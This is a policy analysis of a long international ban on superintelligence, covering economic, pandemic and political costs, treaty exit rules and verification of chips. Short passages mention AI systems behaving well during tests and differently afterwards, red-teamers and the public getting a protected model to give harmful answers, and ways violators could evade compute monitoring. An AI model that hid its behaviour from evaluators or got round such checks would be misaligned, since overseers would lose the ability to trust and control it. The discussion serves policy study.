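| 0.1% | 10% | 22 years | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 years | 9% |
| 0.02% | 10% | 38 years | 0.2% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 163 years | 2% |

The wait in the second row is short because research makes so little difference that the harm from waiting soon exceeds the benefit. None of the four cases supports a permanent ban, though the last supports a halt of more than 150 years. A halt is also worth less if it prevents the safety research that would let it end. Using a related model, Binder suggested that accepting AI risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, which fits some of these cases.

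### Pandemics, collapse and recovery

Severe pandemics are much more common than extinction-level disasters. *Global health 2050* reports at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. In 2021, disaster modellers at the company Metabiota estimated a 2.5 to 3.3 percent annual chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. At that rate, eight to ten such pandemics would occur during a 300-year ban.

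In a 2021 study of epidemics since 1600, Marco Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once in 400 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in three centuries would be about 53 percent. They also thought that environmental change, by bringing people into contact with more animal viruses, could make extreme epidemics up to three times as frequent in the coming decades. At three times the rate, the chance would be about 90 percent.

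When Duke University announced Marani's study, it extended the same curve to an epidemic that killed everyone and expected one within 12,000 years. That is hard to believe, because at a risk of 1 in 12,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 17 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Cities and air travel do make pandemics spread more easily than they did for most of that time. Even so, the frequency of deadly pandemics is a poor guide to the frequency of ones that nobody survives.

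The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and the economy recovered within a few years. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but their states, farms and universities carried on. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of environment and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. A disaster that killed 99 percent of people today would leave more than 80 million alive.

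Whether the survivors could rebuild is an open question. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that they probably could. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that the first farmers lacked. His main worry is that the first industrial societies relied on coal that was easy to reach, and much of it is gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization, also doubts that a second industrial revolution would be easy without that coal. Survivors might use charcoal or hydroelectric power instead, but nobody knows how long it would take to industrialize that way.

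Stagnation under the ban could do enormous harm over three centuries while adding rather little to the risk of extinction. A world with slower science and lower incomes would probably lose more lives in each pandemic, even if AI would have sped up only part of the response. But those deaths would not threaten civilization's survival unless they led to a war or other disaster from which people could not recover.

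### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a much stronger conclusion in favour of superintelligence by counting ordinary deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. He expects that superintelligence, if it went well, could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

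His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect to live longer with it when:

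(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch raises life expectancy for any x below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The limit for an immediate launch also depends on how much people care about the distant future. In another of Bostrom's models, people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year. If waiting would bring no safety progress, this lowers the limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent, because many of the 1,400 years are so far away that they hardly count.

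Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mostly about how long to wait for safety research, and he does not recommend launching at a 97 percent risk. With the 3 percent discount and research that cuts the AI risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait in the appendix is 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20 percent, 11.3 years if it starts at 50 percent, and 17.4 years if it starts at 95 percent. In his models, never launching is best only when the risk is high and research does not lower it.

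He also thinks safety research would go fastest once developers had a system capable of superintelligence but had not yet released it, because they could test the system itself. He would therefore move quickly to that point and be ready to pause there, usually for months or a few years.

These results are weak evidence about whether civilization is fragile, because nearly all the urgency in Bostrom's models comes from ordinary illness and ageing. Someone with 40 years left faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 percent, 25 times the 0.1 percent risk to civilization used above. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing drugs could justify a much longer wait, and that less advanced AI might help to develop them. The argument against a ban might therefore be weaker if the ban left medical research largely free, though today's narrow tools are a long way from ending ageing.

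Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves those of future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper, which included future generations, reached a different result. Even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, because so many people might live afterwards.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this omission alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the case for speed first and leaving future people until later. He also thinks most people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom's models count years and quality of life, and mostly leave out what people want for their descendants or the world. Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population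 before anyone built superintelligence. People could not opt out of a failed launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

A more disturbing objection follows from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which allows x to mean the expected share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. The first calculation then treats two bargains as equal. In one, superintelligence has a 97 percent chance of killing everybody. In the other, it certainly kills 8 billion people so that the remaining 250 million can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

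Bostrom has replied that the first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and he says in his paper that it does not support any particular policy. These replies are fair, but his later models still treat the two bargains as equal, so a government can't use them to decide how much risk to accept on other people's behalf.

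### Dangers that a freeze would avert

A freeze on AI would prevent new dangers as well as new defences. Biological weapons are perhaps the most serious of these dangers. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own areas. The next month, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Answering questions is much easier than growing a virus in a laboratory, so these results do not show that a beginner could make such a weapon.

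AI may help attackers sooner than it helps defenders. A vaccine has to be tested, approved and manufactured, which limits how much time better design can save. Someone releasing a virus doesn't need approval. But attackers still have to obtain materials and master difficult laboratory work, and defenders have far more money and staff. Which side gains more could easily change from one generation of models to the next.

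An estimate of how much risk advanced AI would remove should also count the risk its misuse would add. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and advanced AI would remove half of it, but misuse would add 0.03 percentage points. The net reduction is then only 0.02 points a year, and it would take about 530 years to outweigh a one-time 10 percent risk from building superintelligence. If misuse added more than 0.05 points, building superintelligence would never make up for that initial risk.

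Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, guide swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics or provoke a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, but it is also a reason to stop before developers build them. The two conclusions are compatible because a halt would avert these dangers only if it began before the systems had spread.

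Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep running existing models, including any that already help with biological weapons, and biologists could keep improving the tools for making DNA. The yearly risk of catastrophe could therefore rise even if AI did not advance. If that risk started at 0.1 percent and doubled every 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be about 19 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the yearly risk stayed constant.

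## Political strain and the pressure to abandon the ban

A ban meant to last for centuries would have to survive hundreds of elections and changes of leader. Slow growth might make politics more hostile, and hostile governments might be less willing to keep a costly agreement with their rivals. Even if politics stayed calm, governments might be tempted to leave because the rewards for leaving would grow.

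### Why growth might keep politics calm

Benjamin Friedman argues in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007) that people judge their living standards by whether they live better than they did before and better than the people around them. When most incomes are rising, people can enjoy their own progress and worry less about who is ahead of them. When incomes stall, they guard what they have and become less generous to immigrants, minorities and the poor.

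Friedman, an economist at Harvard, supports this with many cases. The United States sharply restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, after two economic downturns, and relaxed its rules in 1965, during a long boom. The Nazi Party won only 2.6 percent of the German vote in 1928, before the Depression, but 37 percent in July 1932. He also lists exceptions. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s without such a boom, and American democracy grew stronger during the Depression, perhaps because hardship was so widespread that it united people.

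In *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), Friedman predicted that China's citizens would eventually have more political freedom if its economy kept growing. Chinese incomes have more than tripled since then, but China is still a one-party state and abolished presidential term limits in 2018. His account of the United States is selective. He blames stagnant family incomes from the early 1970s to the early 1990s for rising intolerance, but over roughly the same period, Americans' approval of marriage between black and white people rose from 29 to 48 percent, according to Gallup.

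Friedman's argument supports only growth that most people share in. If superintelligence made a few companies enormously rich while ordinary wages stood still, it might do as much political harm as stagnation.

*Growth and Extremism* (Brueckner and Gruener, 2016) found that far-right parties in 16 European countries had more support when economic growth was lower. The paper used surveys from 1970 to 2002 that asked roughly 1,000 people per country, twice a year, how they would vote. It compared each country with itself over time and removed changes common to all 16. When growth in income per person was one percentage point lower, far-right support was about 0.14 percentage points higher in the main estimate and up to one point higher in others. Average support was only 1.6 percent, so even the smaller estimate is noticeable. The paper found no consistent effect on support for the far left.

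To check that slow growth was the cause, Brueckner and Gruener looked at changes in the world oil price, which affect countries that import a lot of oil more than others. The effect remained, and it also remained when they averaged growth over five years, which makes the study more relevant to a ban than most. A country's level of income made no difference, so wealth would not protect a country whose growth had stopped.

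In the earlier projection with constant research effort, productivity growth fell from 1.3 percent a year to about 0.26 percent over a century. These estimates imply that a drop of that size would add between 0.14 and one percentage point to far-right support. Support has risen much more than that since 2002. In Germany's 2025 election, the far-right AfD won about 21 percent, far more than slower growth could explain. An earlier version of the study, *Economic growth and the rise of political extremism* (2010), concluded that extreme parties were unlikely to win majorities in rich countries without an extreme fall in growth.

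The method also has a weakness when applied to a worldwide ban. Brueckner and Gruener removed changes common to all the countries, so they measured what happens when one country grows more slowly than the others. If every country slowed down together, voters would have no faster-growing neighbour to envy, though they would still remember better times.

### Sudden slumps and slow growth

Most research on economic trouble and politics is about sudden shocks. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections and more than 100 financial crises in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third, governments' majorities shrank, and the number of riots, general strikes and anti-government demonstrations more than doubled. Most of these effects had faded after ten years.

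*Going to extremes* (2016), the published version, found no similar effects after ordinary recessions or after severe slumps without a financial crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may blame banking crises on greed and favouritism, and resent the bailouts that follow. On this evidence, a ban would be most dangerous to politics at the start. Investors have put enormous sums into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and a sudden ban could make many of those investments nearly worthless. The losses might set off a financial crisis if banks had lent much of the money, but if shareholders bore most of the losses, the result might be closer to the dot-com crash of 2000, which caused only a mild recession in the United States.

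The evidence on war also concerns economic shocks. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. War itself damages economies, so a correlation between weak growth and conflict could not show which caused the other. They therefore used rainfall, which affects farm incomes but is beyond people's control, to estimate the effect of growth on conflict. A drop in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, when the average chance was 27 percent. Poor young men may be easier to recruit as fighters when they have little other work.

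Other economists have disputed this result for more than a decade. Ciccone, in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, pointed out that rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusually wet year, so a fall in rainfall need not mean a drought. He argued that the apparent effect came from earlier wet years. Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* that his calculations relied on faulty code and outdated conflict data.

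Researchers then studied export prices instead of rain and reached opposite conclusions. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) found that even large price shocks did not start new conflicts, although rising prices seemed to shorten existing ones. *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak* (Ciccone) used the same dataset but calculated the shocks differently, and found that falling prices did start civil wars. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflicts?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 46 natural experiments and found no effect on average, but higher prices for crops that need many workers reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it.

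Income shocks probably cause some conflict in poor farming countries. This is weak evidence about a ban, which would lower growth by about one point over many decades rather than five points in a year. NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War* notes that the link between rainfall and income is weaker outside Africa, so the method can't show whether income shocks cause conflict there.

Research on how people's early lives shape their beliefs is a better guide to the effects of slow growth. The economist Sahil Chinoy and colleagues studied zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. In their main survey, of 20,400 Americans, people who thought this way were more likely to favour limits on immigration, but also redistribution and affirmative action, so the belief is not confined to one party. In surveys from many countries, people who grew up during faster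 economic growth were less likely to think this way. If that relationship is causal, a long ban would gradually produce generations who expected less from cooperation, including cooperation on AI. But the data come from a world in which some growth was normal, and people born into two centuries of stagnation might think differently.

Japan is the best-known case of a rich country that slowed down and stayed calm. Since its property and stock bubbles burst around 1990, income per person has grown by less than 1 percent a year. The Liberal Democratic Party has nevertheless been in government for all but about four years, and crime has fallen substantially since 2002. The strain was more visible in private life, with suicides rising by about a third in 1998 and staying above 30,000 a year until 2011. A nationalist party, Sanseito, made large gains in 2025 with the slogan "Japanese First", but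 that was three decades into the slowdown and after a recent fall in real wages.

Japan was not really stagnating, though. Its growth per person was low partly because its population was ageing, and output per working-age adult grew slightly faster there than in the United States between 1998 and 2019. Japan could also buy new technology invented elsewhere. Italy fared worse. Its income per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, and two populist parties together won half of the vote in 2018. But Italy also went through a debt crisis, so its politics may owe as much to that shock as to slow growth. Both countries remained democracies.

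Before about 1800, almost every society grew very slowly. Some, such as Tokugawa Japan, were stable for centuries, but hardly any were democracies. No modern democracy has yet gone a hundred years without growth. Friedman's argument may well be right over that long a period, even though the evidence from shorter periods is mixed.

### Why the temptation to leave grows

A government could leave the ban even without pressure from angry voters. The gap between what people have and what they could have had without the ban would widen every year, reaching about 45 percent of income after a century in the middle case described earlier. Leaving would also become easier as training methods improved and chips became more widely available.

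Tax havens show how hard it is to hold such an agreement together. Most governments would collect more money if every country taxed companies at a reasonable rate, but a small country can attract a lot of business by charging less. Decades of negotiation have not ended the practice, and the gains from breaking a ban on AI could be far larger. But a country can become a tax haven just by changing its laws, whereas building superintelligence would require chips, engineers and electricity, which are easier to detect.

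Domestic opposition may grow too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people will notice the drawbacks of restraint more than the dangers it prevents. Some will have AI companions and assistants they don't want to lose. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse. By October 2025, about 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI, and dependence on AI has grown since.

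Those users would have little reason to revolt against MIRI's draft treaty, which lets people keep running existing models. Barnett favours such an arrangement partly because it is politically easier. He also notes that job losses and criminal misuse could turn the public against AI. The companies would still object, and he expects them to lobby hard and perhaps use their own AI systems to persuade voters. But he thinks their influence can be reversed, and a company that could no longer develop new models would presumably have less money for lobbying over time.

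The balance of power would also change. A treaty signed now could rest on the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Barnett points out that agreement becomes harder if more countries develop advanced AI or stop following either power, and that a war between the two could make talks impossible. The United States did not exist three hundred years ago, and a ban that lasted another three hundred would almost certainly need the consent of governments that had no part in writing it.

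### How long rivals could trust each other

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models how long two rival countries would voluntarily keep a pause. In the model, one country starts six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research, and both keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly restarted its programme on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it restarted after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond.

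Gan gives each outcome a score. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if they race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time. Cheating stops paying once inspectors have about a 32 percent chance of catching it soon enough:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to search harder to keep that 32 percent chance, so the cost of monitoring rises. Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 points on monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The table shows how that date moves when one assumption changes.

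| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with inspections | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |

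Joint safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is the point at which the model stops applying, because a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned three-year pause ends.

These dates are illustrations, as Gan says, because the scores were not based on evidence. The dates are also very sensitive to the scores. If a successful breakout were worth 4 points instead of 3.2, countries would need 12.5 months to respond, more than they have even on the first day, so the agreement could never start. In the model, a temporary lead is also decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only being first to build such AI mattered, cheating would gain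 the follower little.

Greater fear of AI does not always make cooperation easier. Gan also ran the model with the much higher dangers assumed in the scenario it is based on, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not believable until safety research has made a race less deadly. Under these assumptions, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

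The most important assumption for a permanent ban is how fast computing power grows. By month 18.9, each country has almost nine times as much computing power as it started with. If chip production allowed growth of only 10 percent a year, the same increase would take about 23 years. Strict limits on chips and research could therefore make the agreement last for decades instead of months. But the same limits would slow supercomputing and science, and governments that loosened them to help researchers would have less time to respond to one another's cheating.

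### Bans that governments reversed under pressure

The United States banned the production and sale of alcohol in January 1920 and repealed the ban in December 1933, near the bottom of the Depression. The usual explanation, argued by the economists Donald Boudreaux and Adam Pritchard, is that Congress needed the revenue. Alcohol taxes had supplied close to a third of federal revenue before the income tax began in 1913, and income tax receipts fell by about two-thirds between 1930 and 1933. Alcohol provided about 9 percent of federal revenue in the first budget year after repeal.

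Prohibition was repealed during the Depression, but it faced strong opposition before then. In a 1922 magazine poll, about 60 percent of respondents wanted to repeal the law or loosen it. The figure was about 70 percent in the spring of 1930, before the worst of the slump. Such polls were unrepresentative, but lawbreaking was widespread and wealthy opponents were organising throughout the 1920s. The Depression probably brought repeal forward by some years, rather than ending a policy that would otherwise have lasted.

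Recent decisions on nuclear power give clearer evidence of economic pressure. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors by 2025. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared, the government decided to keep two of them running for another ten years, citing energy security. The coalition included green parties that had long supported closure. A change of government cannot explain that decision, so the energy shock very likely caused it. The shock is a weaker explanation for the full repeal in May 2025, which came after an election brought in a more pro-nuclear coalition.

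Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and restarted only some of them over the next decade. In 2022 the government announced that it would speed up restarts and consider building new reactors. A newspaper poll in early 2023 found a majority in favour of restarts for the first time since the accident. The same party was in power before and after energy prices rose, and it had always been friendly to nuclear power, so the high prices seem to have changed what voters would accept more than what ministers wanted.

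Germany faced the same shock but kept its last three reactors running for only three and a half months beyond their planned closure. It shut them in April 2023, although polls showed that most Germans thought this was a mistake. Even severe economic pressure can therefore fail to end a ban that most voters want reversed, if the governing parties care enough about keeping it.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would have an advantage that was missing in these cases, because voters would be giving up something nobody has used. Drinkers remembered beer, and Belgians could see the reactors they were about to lose. Slow growth would also rarely produce a shock like that of 2022, though a war or a pandemic might if people came to believe that better AI would have saved them.

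### A sudden collapse

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows how quickly an informal ban can end. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons that November while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It had clearly been preparing for some time, and it tested dozens more bombs by the end of the year, including the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test.

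If an AI ban ended like this, developers could use all the chips and methods that had built up in the meantime. Suppose that over 20 years, the computing power available for a large training run grew by 10 percent a year and methods improved by 5 percent a year despite the research limits:

- computing power: 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7
- methods: 1.05^20 ≈ 2.7
- combined: about 18-fold

An 18-fold jump may be smaller than it sounds. Before a ban, the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while methods improved about threefold. Together, those trends would produce an 18-fold gain in little more than a year. A loosely enforced pause could lead to a much larger jump. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, even without better methods.

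The jump would also come at a bad time, because a government that had just broken a treaty would be racing rivals about to do the same, with little time to test each system before building the next. Many of the people with experience of training large models might have retired by then. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and a pause that ended this way would be an example.

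The years of restraint might still have been worthwhile if researchers had used them to make AI safer. In Gan's model, a 12-month joint pause followed by a planned restart lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures apply only if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent. Safety research would help much less if only one side had done it, or if the country that abandoned the ban ignored it.

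### A pause that nobody dares to end

Other critics of a pause worry about the opposite, that governments would keep extending it. Germany's nuclear policy shows how this can happen. In March 2011, a few days after the Fukushima accident began, the government suspended its oldest reactors for three months. Before the three months were over, it had decided to close every reactor permanently.

A pause on AI could be even harder to end. If the law required proof that a new system was safe, developers might never be able to provide it, since a capable system could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Progress in understanding how models work might eventually solve this, but nobody can say when. Meanwhile, chips and methods would accumulate, increasing the possible jump in capability when the pause ended and giving the regulator a stronger reason each year to refuse to end it.

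Officials would also be blamed more for allowing a harmful system than for extending the ban. Everyone would know which regulator had allowed a system that caused a disaster, but if a cure for dementia arrived 30 years late, few people would ever connect the delay to the ban's extension. Medicine regulators face a similar problem, but they can at least look at how a drug worked in trials or in other countries, whereas a worldwide ban would leave no other country to look at.

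People might get used to the ban. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln studied Germans after reunification and found that those from the communist East still wanted more from the state than those from the West. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. After a century of policing AI research, people might likewise come to see the controls and the slow progress as normal.

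Other pauses suggest that a ban can be extended indefinitely, but that this is not guaranteed. Governments ended the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding within a few years. After the nuclear test moratorium collapsed, the three nuclear powers signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere and is still in force. It has lasted partly because they gave up very little, since they could continue testing underground. Bans on cloning human babies have also lasted, but few people want to do it. Governments would have much stronger reasons to end a ban on AI, at least while voters and ministers believed they were missing something valuable.

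## Ways to limit the damage

Governments would be less likely to abandon a ban suddenly, or to keep it forever by default, if they agreed at the start how it would end. While the ban lasted, they could reduce the harm by monitoring chips less intrusively, spending more on other research and setting computers aside for science.

### Writing an end into the treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt they propose. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They would also have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious, internationally monitored project would have to take over development.

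These conditions appear in the explanation of the treaty but not in its articles. The articles make the agreement indefinite and require a conference every three years to review how it is working. As written, the draft is therefore a permanent ban, though its drafters hope governments will treat it as conditional.

An exit rule matters most when governments disagree. Under the draft, any member of the treaty's council can block a relaxation. The founding members are the United States and China, but the council can expand, and each new member would get a veto. Suppose the conditions for a relaxation have been met, and each member independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing that they have. Two members would both agree 64 percent of the time, while five would all agree 33 percent of the time. A member that lagged in AI might use its veto to hold back its rivals, whatever it thought about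 safety. Countries outside the council could recommend changes but not vote on them.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a treaty that would end after five years by default. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for gradually raising the cap on training compute. If the member countries could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A single country could then end the treaty by blocking the extension, whereas under MIRI's draft a single country could keep the ban in place.

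A ban that expires unless governments renew it would be very unlikely to become permanent by accident. Suppose two governments had to renew a ban every five years, and each had a 90 percent chance of agreeing each time. The ban would have a 53 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 2 percent chance of lasting a century. But it might lapse while superintelligence was still dangerous. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, for five years only two days before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired, although both countries still have nuclear weapons.

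Finke examined treaties on weapons, warships and pollution, and none of them contains conditions that would end it completely. Governments would therefore have little precedent to follow. The table gives Finke's ratings of five possible rules.

| Rule for relaxing the cap | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to restart on that day |
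| Progress in safety research and other preparations | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the ban to continue could cause one |
| A joint international project | Medium | High | A country whose participation is required could refuse to join |
| No rule | Medium | High | The ban may outlast the danger |

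Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the rules, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. Nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the rules too soon.

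Raising the cap in steps would limit the harm from such mistakes. An increase from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would let biologists train successors to ESM3 and Evo 2 and still keep the cap well below the largest training runs of 2025. Governments could lower the cap again if the new models proved dangerous, but they could not recall models that developers had already published.

### Checking chips where they are

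Scher and colleagues see only two feasible options for today's chips, gathering them at monitored sites or destroying them, because the chips have weak security. If chips could securely report their own activity, many laboratories could keep their machines and run them without an inspector present.

The draft's estimate of two to five years covers only the development of such chips, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Retrofitting existing chips would take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. If manufacturers had to make new chips instead, that could take about four years, for a total of six to nine.

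*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that many chips already have some of the features needed to enforce limits on their use. Google, for example, remotely checks that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But companies rarely design these features to resist a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. CNAS estimates that leading firms could strengthen them in 18 months to four years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so the burden on scientists would probably be heaviest in the first years of a ban.

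Governments could use simpler checks in the meantime. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect violations. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and need relatively little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Until engineers have developed these much further, a determined violator could probably get around all three.

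Several imperfect checks can work well together. If three independent checks each caught a violation 70 percent of the time, at least one would catch it 97 percent of the time. Inspectors could then do without the most intrusive checks. The combined rate would be lower if the same weakness affected more than one check. For example, a loyal and well-disciplined staff might defeat both interviews and a whistleblower programme.

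A physics laboratory could use sensors on its chips' power supplies to show that it was only running simulations, without revealing its code, but someone would have to guard the sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test of such a sensor on a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of readings, software could tell with 97 percent accuracy whether the chip was training a language model, running one or doing something other than AI. Deliberately disguised training was harder to catch. Power use alone probably would not show whether a training run was for a weather model or a chatbot, so AI researchers would still need to open their code to inspectors.

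*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later ask for the original data, check that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility examine it. A hospital could keep its records private unless an auditor asked for them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

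Better verification is one of the few measures that could help both science and security. It also has risks, especially if governments can switch chips off remotely. A hacker might find a flaw that disabled thousands of chips at once, or a government might threaten to shut down a rival's hospitals. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce the risk of such threats more than the risk of hacking.

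### Faster progress in other fields

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if people fear a ban would slow the world down too much, governments should speed it up in other areas. They would let companies build more nuclear power plants and let biochemists do more experiments, though not on deadly viruses. They also think that American drug regulators cause more deaths through delay than they prevent.

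Neither faster approval of drug trials nor more nuclear power would make it much easier to build superintelligence secretly. Faster approval could help medicine a great deal, since even generous estimates of the time AI could have saved left most of the COVID-19 vaccine timeline unchanged. But faster trials would also let more unsafe drugs through unless regulators improved their methods. More nuclear power would help the climate but would not replace lost discoveries in other fields.

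Public research funding could replace some of the productivity gains lost to a ban. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified every major change in research funding at five American agencies since the Second World War and tracked productivity afterwards. They estimate that civilian government research has returned 140 to 210 percent, far more than roads and other infrastructure. They also estimate that it accounts for about a fifth of postwar productivity growth in business. The gains became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence that military research raised productivity in that time.

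Suppose the United States doubled its civilian research spending and kept it there until the stock of research had also doubled. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates give two figures for the eventual gain in productivity:

- direct effect only: 2^0.06 ≈ 1.04, or 4 percent
- with knock-on effects, such as more public infrastructure: 1.5^0.2 ≈ 1.08, or 8 percent

The second calculation uses 1.5 because civilian work is about half of all government research, so doubling it raises the total by half. In the earlier projections, keeping research effort constant for 20 years left productivity about 7 percent lower than steady growth would have. The extra spending could therefore make up for half to all of that loss, though some of the gain might come after the 20 years.

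The cost of doubling federal spending on civilian research would be manageable. Federal research spending was about $192 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), so doubling the civilian half would cost roughly $96 billion a year. *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025), published by ITIF, whose president opposes a ban, estimates that such a cut would save $620 billion over ten years but shrink the economy by nearly $1 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects increases and cuts of similar size to have roughly opposite effects, so a 20 percent increase might add about as much to the economy as the cut would remove.

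Extra research spending could not so easily make up for a century of lost progress. In the middle case described earlier, existing models double research effort, and productivity after 100 years is 2.0 times today's level instead of 3.7. By the same equation, closing that gap would take another sevenfold increase in research effort from the start of the ban. The world spends roughly 2.5 percent of its income on research, so a sevenfold increase would raise that to about 18 percent. Israel spends the largest share of any country, about 6 percent. Jones thinks the number of researchers could eventually rise that much, but it would take decades.

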